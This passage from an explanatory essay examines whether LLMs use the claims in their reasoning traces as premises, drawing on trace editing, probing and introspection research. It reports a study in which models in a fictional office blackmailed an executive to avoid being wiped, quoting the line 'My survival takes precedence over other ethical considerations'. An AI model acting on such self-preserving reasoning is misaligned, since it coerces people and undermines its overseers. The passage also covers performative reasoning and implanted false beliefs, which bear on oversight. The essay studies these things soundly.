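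The researchers estimated that the second model, which wrote the planted mistakes, produced a plausible one only about 80% of the time. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a more controlled procedure, in which researchers checked each chain by hand, changed one number in it, generally by three or less in either direction, and let the same model finish.

Forced answers have a more serious problem with long traces. A claim that the model needs can look idle if the model is forced to answer straight after it, before doing the rest of the working. In the van example, a model that has written "15:30" but has not yet added the drive may guess. That guess would be no better than one made before it wrote the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the departure time contributed nothing.

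### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

The remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning after each edit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's output. They took ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning, and compared the answers with those from the first set.

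The two methods give different results about which sentences matter. Calculations appear to matter most with forced answers, but plans and second thoughts do with resampling, where calculations and recalled facts matter less.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, and the reasoning at first leads toward 5 × 4 = 20. At the thirteenth sentence, the model turns to converting the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct final answer jumps. Forced answers do not show this change at all, because the model does not yet have the result of the conversion. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The model then identifies the conflict with 20, rechecks the arithmetic, and explains that the first estimate counted an extra zero because the leading 6 is 110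 in binary, not 0110.

The model proposed "20 bits" and dropped that answer after finding a directly relevant consideration, which is what revision requires, at least on the surface. In Staffel's terms, the 20 was probably transitional all along, so the episode is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a premise it had settled on.

Calculations and facts can score low even when the model uses them. If you delete "the van leaves at 15:30" and the timetable is still in the prompt, the model will probably write the same thing again a line later, and the answer will not change. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore removed a sentence's content each time it came back. They call the number of removals needed to keep it from returning the sentence's resilience, and they measured the sentence's effect only in runs where the content never returned.

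Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional office in which an AI assistant learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their traces included declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These declarations stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, fewer than any other kind of sentence required, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The declarations therefore resembled Dennett's idle opinions, even though they looked like the premise of the whole argument. They note that the result does not rule out a concern for survival that operates inside the network without depending on such sentences.

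Researchers also cannot tell whether a model uses a sentence from how well that sentence predicts the answer. In the same paper, a small model decides whether to interview job candidates. When it writes "Therefore, the answer is no", its final answer is no 99% of the time, yet that sentence has almost no effect on the decision because the earlier text has already settled it. Remarks that a candidate is overqualified do lower the chance of an interview.

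Macar and colleagues also tested whether an inserted sentence affects the model's behavior as much as one the model generates at that point in the trace. They inserted sentences into the blackmail traces that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's traces in other runs. For comparison, they sampled the model repeatedly at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences sometimes eliminated blackmail, while the inserted sentences barely changed its rate.

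The contrast was much smaller in the lines immediately after the insertion, where the trace's plan shifted after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of the others. The model seems to have often taken up the foreign sentences briefly and then gone back to what it had been doing. If so, it failed to persist in relying on those sentences, but it had not produced them in the first place.

The sentences from the model's other traces did no better than the handwritten ones, although they were in its own style. Fit with the preceding text therefore explains the results more simply than the idea that the model recognises its own claims. A sentence sampled on the spot continues the current line of thought, whereas an imported one interrupts it. Under either explanation, a small effect for a handwritten edit may underestimate how much the model relies on claims that arise naturally. Quanta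 Magazine cites researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley who found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal causal impact on the models' answers to mathematics questions. The same caution applies to this figure, because some of those steps may be unused, but others may be claims that the rest of the trace repeats.

### How often models correct a planted error

A model with a good premising policy should give up a planted false claim once it has reason to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them could solve, and later on science and logic questions. They interrupted correct traces at five points and altered the text in seven ways. Some insertions were false, such as a faulty step or an invented mathematical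 fact, and one was a correct step written by another model. Each model then completed each of its own altered traces eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Recovery was close to complete in most conditions. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones. In one comparison, with alterations made 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B recovered from 99.3% of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from 94.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 65.3%. The strongest models also stayed above 99% accuracy after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

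The continuations suggest that the models read these planted claims, even though the claims score near zero on the effect measure. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers inserted a supposed fact that the difference is always 10. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and restored the 12. When the inserted step was a correct one from another model, it also wrote "Wait", but then confirmed the step with an example and kept it.

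The trace lengths support the same conclusion. A correct step from another model lengthened QwQ-32B's trace by 8%, and a false fact lengthened it by 18%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the increases were 1% and 15%. If foreign wording alone had triggered the extra text, true and false insertions should have lengthened the traces by about the same amount. The models apparently did more work because the claim was false, so they met the condition of revision in a case where the problem itself gave a reason to revise.

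Expressions of doubt seem to help. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt. The share rises sharply after a planted error and returns to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the trace so far, the paraphrases removed much of the hedging. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident tone, and its accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrases probably left the claims alone but suppressed the checking, though the drop could also reflect a failure to use claims independently of their wording.

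Adding the word "Wait" after an insertion raised the recovery rate on the logic questions, by up to 20 percentage points when the insertion was the start of an unrelated train of thought. Adding it after a correct step changed the rate by less than one point. The word seems to prompt a check whose outcome depends on the claim, since it contains no reason to doubt anything. If it simply made models abandon whatever came before, it should have lowered the rate after correct steps.

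*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) used a harsher test and found much worse performance. The researchers began the trace with a long passage of reasoning the model had not produced, such as a complete wrong solution by a weaker model or a solution to an unrelated question, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original value. The larger models could identify unrelated passages almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but this ability mostly didn't help when the same passages began their own traces.

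In 28 of 30 failures the researchers read, a 70-billion-parameter model continued the unrelated passage. In 29 of the 30, it also reconsidered something, but only a detail of the wrong problem. Adding an instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. The sentence "But wait, let me think again" helped with the wrong solutions, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

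The two studies' results are consistent if revision depends on the text surrounding the error. Von Recum and colleagues planted one bad step in an otherwise correct trace, so the error contradicted a lot of the nearby text. Yang and colleagues supplied a coherent wrong trace that contradicted only the question. A person can also follow a consistent story a long way before checking how it started. But someone who uses premises to answer a question should notice that they concern a different question. A model that can see this when asked but continues anyway is following the text more than any policy.

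Planted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined unedited traces with at least one detected failure. On a standard set of competition problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these cases, compared with 17.8% for ordinary chat models. Both rates are far below the recovery rates of more than 90% for planted errors. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve, whereas a model that makes an error unprompted may lack the knowledge needed to notice it.

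### The same error from the user

The control in which a user supplies the claim exists in a clean form. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and placed it either at the end of the user's message or in the model's own reply, with everything else the same. He then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

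A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own turn.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. These models corrected the error when a user appeared to have made it, but usually left it uncorrected in their own replies. This difference rules out one simple version of the view that text is only text, in which a sentence must have the same influence wherever it appears.

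Tsui traces the blind spot to training data in which polished answers almost never contain a correction. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples with corrections reduced it by 76%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89%. A person with a policy of using a figure might check it if someone said "wait", but would not normally give it up for that reason, so the blind spot is probably not a policy of keeping a premise.

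Reasoning models behave differently. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached the right answer to grade-school problems 91.6% of the time after an error in its own turn and 88.9% after the same error from the user, so its blind spot was slightly negative:

1 − 0.916 / 0.889 ≈ −0.03

The smaller eight-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the simplest questions, but the gap was small for most reasoning models. Qwen3-14B gives the most direct comparison because it can run with or without a reasoning stage. After an error in its own turn, it recovered 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it.

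This is a largely negative result for ownership. The models most likely to have premising policies treated an error in much the same way whoever seemed to have made it. Von Recum and colleagues found something similar when they let one model finish another's trace. QwQ-32B recovered from 97.1% of alterations in traces by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only slightly fewer than in its own. But errors are a poor test of ownership, since anyone should drop a clear error, whether or not they made it. A better test would use a reasonable but optional claim, such as planning on a 15:50 departure when the timetable lists 15:30, and compare how the model treats a figure it chose with how it treats one it was given.

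Tsui's design also cannot separate the effect of who made a claim from the effect of where it appears. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts a reply, while an error in the model's own turn comes partway through one, and starting a new reply may itself encourage checking. Tsui therefore draws a conclusion only about conversational role, not authorship. Neither he nor von Recum and colleagues tested the same claim introduced by "suppose" or placed inside a quotation. The closest test was an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph that von Recum and colleagues inserted. One model recognised that it was about the American Civil War and set it aside, but a paragraph about slavery is easy to ignore in a problem about two-digit numbers. These experiments do not settle the harder question of whether models keep a relevant supposition out of their final answers.

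### Models trained on corrupted traces

Other experiments change the traces that a model learns from and do not edit its output. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes maze experiments of this kind by Kambhampati's group. Each network trained on 500,000 mazes, with traces that recorded searches by A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always tries the most promising one next. Because every line of these traces has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a trace is valid.

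On mazes like those in its training data, a network trained only on solutions found a correct path 10% of the time. Training with correct traces raised this to 80%, and training with traces swapped between mazes raised it to 83%. On a second kind of maze, accuracy was 89% with swapped traces and 56% with correct ones. The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, which suggests to Valmeekam and colleagues that traces need to be consistent in form but need not be true.

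Reinforcement learning widened the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity. In one network trained on correct records, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. A network trained on swapped records reached 99.5% accuracy but still produced no valid traces.

A trace can therefore make a network much more accurate without serving as a set of claims about the problem. Use in Cohen's sense requires more than improved accuracy. A person who counts under her breath to steady herself benefits from the numbers without using them as premises, and the swapped networks may benefit from the text in a similar way.

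An obvious reply is that these networks were built to behave this way, since they never learned a language in which sentences bear on one another and were trained on traces that had nothing to do with the mazes beside them. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine also accepted that negative findings about small open models may not apply to the latest systems.

Several results have weakened the first part of the reply. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly the same results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Kambhampati and colleagues describe question-answering experiments with Llama and Qwen models in which training on incorrect steps with correct final answers worked better than training on correct steps. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained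 on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also reports gains from training on traces that end in wrong answers, and suggests that how closely a trace resembles what the model would write anyway can matter as much as whether it is correct.

The last two results are less damaging than they sound because both papers classify a trace by its final answer. A long trace with a wrong answer may contain dozens of sound steps and one mistake, so a student could still learn a lot of good algebra from it. The swapped mazes and the incorrect steps in the question-answering experiments are a stronger challenge because the researchers corrupted the steps themselves.

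The second part of the reply is more convincing. Corrupting the training data shows what a model can learn to do without, but not whether an ordinary reasoning model depends on the claims it writes. Edits to such models' traces show that it often does. Kambhampati and colleagues could accept this, since they deny only that people can read the text as a logical route to the answer, and they expressly exempt research on how the text helps the model. But von Recum and colleagues found that models did more work after a false step than after a true one, which is hard to explain unless the ordinary meaning of the step affected what the models did.

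Reinforcement learning may also restore a connection that corrupted examples have broken. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tests this with 361 training configurations, which vary the kind of error, its position, how many examples contain it, and whether the trace, the final answer or both are wrong. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on worked examples.) If the title is right, the maze networks may have failed to recover valid traces because they had learned no better way to reason that reinforcement learning could favour, whereas an ordinary language model has already learned from plenty of human reasoning. Editing the traces of a model trained on corrupted steps could connect the two kinds of experiment. If moving a single square in a swapped record changed the path, the network would be responding to text that has no bearing on its maze, so a large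 effect would not be evidence of a premise.

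## Measurements of the model's internal states as the trace is written

Researchers can directly measure the internal state of an open model as it writes a trace. Editing the trace shows how a claim affects what the model writes next, but reveals little about that state. For each token the model processes, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record at every point in the trace. They can use these recordings to test whether the model's answer is already determined while its text still treats the question as open, or whether the model represents a supposition differently from a claim it treats as true.

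### What a probe can and cannot show

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that the van will arrive in time. They collect activations from many delivery problems, label each case "in time" or "late", and look for weights w and a constant b that make

P(in time) = σ(w · x + b)

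high for the first label and low for the second. Here x is the list of activations at one token, w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further x lies along it, the higher the probability. If the probe also works on new problems, the activations contain the information.

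Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. A probe might read the departure time from the activations of a model that took the arrival time straight from a timetable. The probe may also have learned to read something else that correlated with the label in the training problems, such as the length of the drive. And a flexible enough probe can compute an answer from information that the model never combined. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

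A reading of 0.95 for "the van arrives in time" could come from a belief, an accepted premise, or a temporary leaning toward one answer. The reading resembles a credence, whereas acceptance is a policy that concerns what the model would do with the claim in other circumstances.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared activations with text in two open reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that require several steps. The researchers cut each trace at successive points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to the cut, forced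 the model to answer at that point, and gave the trace so far to a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the option the trace indicated or replied that it did not yet indicate one.

Probes that read a single token did little better than chance. The ones that worked, called attention probes, look at all the tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each. If xᵢ stands for the activations at token i, the probe forms an average

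z = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ

in which the weights α add up to 1, and predicts the answer from z. Information about the answer therefore seems to sit at particular places in the trace, and not at every token.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer accurately from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose through the trace and took the difference between the slopes. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

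| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 showed a stark contrast between easy and hard questions, while GPT-OSS kept about half of its gap on the hard ones. Model size also mattered. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, so a small model may need to reason through a question that a large model settles at once. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

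Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model keeps reasoning in text without revealing that it is already confident. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe gave option B more than 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change. The reading did change on a question about the programming language Python. It climbed to 90% for an answer that fits an older version of the language, but at the 38th step R1 noticed that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe's reading both shifted to a different answer.

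The monitor also labelled steps in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's reading stayed at 90% or more throughout. About 2.0% of the steps in those traces received one of these labels, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect genuine uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The figures support a weaker claim, because such steps also occurred in traces where the reading stayed high, although some of them may have expressed doubt about a detail and not about the answer.

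Reconsiderations in the trace also did not reliably coincide with changes inside the model. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the leading answer and checked the ten steps on either side. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the jump. The pattern also changed with the size of the window and of the jump. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but it does not show that the model has just dropped a claim, which is what the revision condition concerns.

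### What a settled answer means for acceptance

If R1 has settled on option B before it writes a sentence, the claims in its trace are not premises from which it reached B, so they fail the condition of use, at least for that answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the later text changed few answers.

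The deliberation may still have been genuine. An exam candidate may see at once that B is right and still check A, C and D before she writes it down. By the monitor's standard she is performing, because she has not announced her answer, but everything she has written may be true. Boppana and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model tends to lose reward for irrelevant or false text but not for long-winded text that withholds the answer.

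On Soter's account of gating, a model that leans heavily toward B might instead hold B back and treat the question as open while it assesses the options on their merits. The probe would read B in either case, so it can't distinguish gating from reasoning text that has no effect on the model's leaning, but editing the trace might. Inserting a strong argument against B mid-trace should lower the reading for B if the model is treating the question as open, and leave it unchanged if the text has no effect.

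These probes also don't test premising directly, because they decode the model's answer rather than the premises it uses to reach that answer. A model could rely on 15:30 as the departure time throughout a trace while the arrival time is still undecided, or settle on "yes" without having fixed a departure time. The slow rise on GPQA is what one would expect if the model was reasoning from premises, but it doesn't show what those premises are.

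### An agent that must find a key

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's decisions and the claims behind them. They had GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, move through a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. On each turn it saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, wrote a trace, and chose left, right, up or down. Two hundred runs produced 3,194 decisions.

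Probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, once just before the reasoning and once just after. The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each situation, by finding the values that best explained the moves it made. They could then ask whether a move made sense given what the model registered and what it seemed to want:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

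Both expectations average over the positions where the agent might be according to the probes. In an example the researchers constructed, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Reasoning cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, which means the model's moves fitted its information better. But the probes read that information less accurately after reasoning. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 34.8% to 13.1% for the exact position. The result for the gap also depends on estimates of the model's values, which were poor. They predicted only 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when guessing among four moves would give 25%.

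Simpler evidence also suggests that the model can have information without using it. In three decisions the model walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, though, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved.

The researchers also cut the traces of 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move at every cut. They define commitment as the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the text also contained a clear final statement of the chosen move. Commitment came before that statement in 99.87% of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

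The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the settling point can be identified only in hindsight. The preference settled before the text had mentioned any candidate move in only 37% of decisions. More often, the model had written down at least one candidate before its preference stopped changing, and it announced its choice much later. These measurements suggest that the model did not secretly decide and then pretend to deliberate for 500 tokens.

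The text also changed after the settling point. The share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% to 29%, while the share working out moves rose from 25% to 45%. Words related to checking became nearly four times as frequent. A model that was checking a provisional choice would write like this, and Staffel's account of transitional attitudes fits that situation well.

Changes in the model's preferred move rarely coincided with changes in its answers about its surroundings. The researchers asked it six questions at successive points, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. An answer became right or wrong in only 14 of 682 changes of preferred move. In 66 of 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Acceptance can vary in this way while belief stays fixed, but so can ordinary planning. Someone who knows where the walls are may still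 lose track of the best route, and none of the six questions was about the route.

### Transplanted text and edited activations

To find out what the decision depends on, Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one decision with the opening of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. They used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the transplanted trace and then made the model choose a move. At all three lengths, the model mostly followed the transplanted text, giving that trace's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made for that prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move as intended in only 1.0% of cases.

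Adding a single sentence to the trace often changed the model's forced choice. The researchers inserted a line claiming that a second look at the grid showed that the current runner-up was the correct move. When the model assigned its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the forced choice switched to the runner-up every time. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

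Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens before the forced answer because a probe there could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was. When they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction of the same size. Replacing the entire 12-token state at one layer with the state from another decision worked better, but produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases.

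One interpretation is that the working premise is stored in the written text, and the network stores little internally and rereads the text at each step, as in Levy and colleagues' whiteboard analogy. The results from the shortest transplants fit this interpretation best. Early in a trace the model mostly describes the grid, so the first 10% of a foreign trace presumably gave the wrong position for the agent. If the model's move followed from that description, the model was relying on the written position even though the prompt showed the true one.

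That would be strong evidence that the model used the premise and equally clear evidence that it failed to revise it. A person who had adopted "I am next to the door" as a premise would give it up after looking at the map or learning that the note came from someone else's journey. The map was in the model's context throughout. Yang and colleagues found the same thing when they started traces with solutions to unrelated questions.

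The comparison with activations is uneven, though, because a transplanted passage changes what every layer computes at possibly hundreds of tokens, whereas the activation edits touched at most 12. If information about a decision is scattered across the trace, as the failure of single-token probes in *Reasoning Theater* suggests, editing one small stretch should have little effect. Okcu and colleagues claim only that these particular edits gave little control, and they had no direction already known to steer this model that they could use to check their method.

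The added sentence has a different weakness. It names a move but gives no reason for it. The agent also had to answer immediately. The models that Macar and colleagues tested often dropped a foreign sentence after a few lines, and the agent might have done the same if it could have continued.

Text can affect a model only through the activations it produces, so the two are not really alternatives. A sharper experiment would make them differ at a single claim, by leaving "15:30" in the trace but replacing the activations at those tokens with ones recorded when the text read "16:30". If the model then wrote 18:30, it would be using the internal state as its premise, and the written figure would only be the usual cause of that state.

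### Words that the model did not choose

The condition of ownership requires a model to distinguish its own commitments from claims it merely encounters. Højer's analysis seemed to make this unlikely, because the context is the same whether the model wrote a sentence in the trace or someone else inserted it. Lindsey (2025) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models can nevertheless disown an inserted word, and investigated how they do it.

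Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said it was an accident. In another condition, Lindsey added a pattern of activations associated with bread before the word appeared. The model was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern later, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

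The model's verdict therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared. Lindsey describes that state as a representation of the output the model was about to produce. This refines Højer's point without refuting it. In normal use the earlier text determines that state, so the model has no separate record that would reveal an inserted word. But the earlier text also makes some words more likely to come next, and "bread" was not one of them.

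A premise in a trace would rarely stand out so clearly. Suppose the model is choosing a cautious departure time and gives 15:50 a probability of 0.4 and 15:45 a probability of 0.35. A random draw selects 15:50, but if a researcher had inserted 15:45 instead, it would have fitted the model's earlier state almost as well. A model with only this mechanism could recognize that it hadn't written an absurd figure, but could not distinguish a premise it had adopted from a plausible alternative that someone had inserted. Even when the mechanism works, it detects only whether the model wrote the premise, which doesn't show commitment to it, just as people often say things without committing themselves to them.

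It is also unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated that test with large open models and found that the models could often detect something odd without being able to identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This kind of detection could alert a model that its trace contained something foreign, but the model would still have to identify the claim.

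Random words are easy for a model to disown because nothing depends on them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues took two-option choices on which a model had a consistent preference and inserted the opposite answer into its reply. When asked to look out for tampering, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the inserted answers and never flagged an untouched one. Models also often returned to their usual preference without mentioning that anything was wrong. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. This difference is some evidence against ownership, because a model that owned its premises would refuse to rely on a claim on the grounds that the claim was not its own.

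### Markers of truth in assertion, fiction and role play

The condition of status needs a different kind of measurement, one that shows how the network represents a claim's standing. Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a probe, when the text asserts a premise, tracks the assertion or the model's own assessment of the premise. These roughly correspond to Cohen's acceptance and belief, respectively.

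The experiments used small models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families and school science questions. One question asked when New York has its shortest days. Statements such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" preceded the answer, and the prompt labelled them either correct or incorrect. In one set of readings from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, answers that followed from the premises received an average probability of 0.92 when the prompt labelled the premises correct, 0.60 when it labelled them incorrect, and 0.50 when there were no premises. The model relied mostly on what the text asserted, since relying entirely on its own knowledge would have produced equal readings in the first two cases. A comparison of two versions of OLMo suggested that training a model to follow instructions strengthens this tendency.

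Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for a premise toward "false" along the probe's direction, and the probe's reading for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is causal evidence that a network uses the standing of a premise when it assesses what follows. Most work on truth probes lacks such evidence. But they measured the effect with the probe and not in the model's answers, and irrelevant statements moved the same kind of reading more than half as much as relevant ones did. The experiment separates going by the text from going by one's own opinion, but it can't separate accepting a premise from supposing it, because none of the premises began with "suppose".

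Fiction provides something nearer to a supposition. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its readings φ for a set of questions q as

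margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means the probe ranks true answers above false ones. The training examples included a conversation in which the user declares it "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose, so that the probe would not just learn which reply the conversation called for.

The researchers then replayed scripted conversations in which the model's side makes increasingly strange claims. In one, it praises the power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras turned negative, so the probe ranked false answers above true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%, and the margin for science questions stayed roughly the same.

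Science-fiction stories had a much smaller effect, and the margins hardly moved after one about a civilisation inside the sun. Both the story and the claims about chakras were in the model's own turn, so whose turn the text was in can't explain the difference. The network apparently represents the story as fiction. This is the best internal evidence so far for the condition of status, although a whole, clearly labelled story is easier to keep apart than a one-line supposition in the middle of a calculation.

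The role play is harder to classify. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings reversed each time the model switched sides. Bratman holds that belief does not vary with context, so a reading that reverses with every speech is unlikely to reflect a belief. Lampinen and colleagues likewise think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing. This change could be acceptance within a context or pretence. Bratman distinguishes the two by whether the claim also enters into private planning, as the builder's $58,000 does, but the researchers did not give the model any task in which it could have relied on the claims about chakras. The model's answers and readings also changed together, so there is no sign of a separate underlying belief.

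Truth probes can be misleading when applied to reasoning traces. If a model adopts 15:50 as the departure time for its plan, a probe may well classify "the van leaves at 15:50" as true, even though the model's best estimate is 15:30.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to separating belief from acceptance by combining probes with tests of whether a model would defend a claim. They gave Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their methods included a persuasive system prompt and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted.

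Both the prompted and the trained models used most of the facts in relevant tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told a model to answer from first principles according to what it actually believed, or had another model argue with it, the prompted models often gave up the fact. The trained models mostly kept the facts, except for some of the most absurd ones.

The prompted models behaved rather like Ally, who uses her client's innocence in court but doesn't defend it when someone asks what she really thinks. Telling a model to pretend that the false claim was true had much the same result. Yet an ordinary truth probe didn't distinguish the prompted models from the trained ones, because in both it mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A model can therefore have a high reading on such a probe for a claim that it will drop as soon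 as someone asks for its own opinion.

Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any direction in its internal states that separated the falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. One such probe drew partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions. They caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, partly because their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often.

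After one model was trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Different questions may have drawn out different parts of what the model had learned. Its behaviour resembles acceptance without belief, but it had no purpose for which the law was useful, and nothing suggests that it could have stopped using the law once a task was over.

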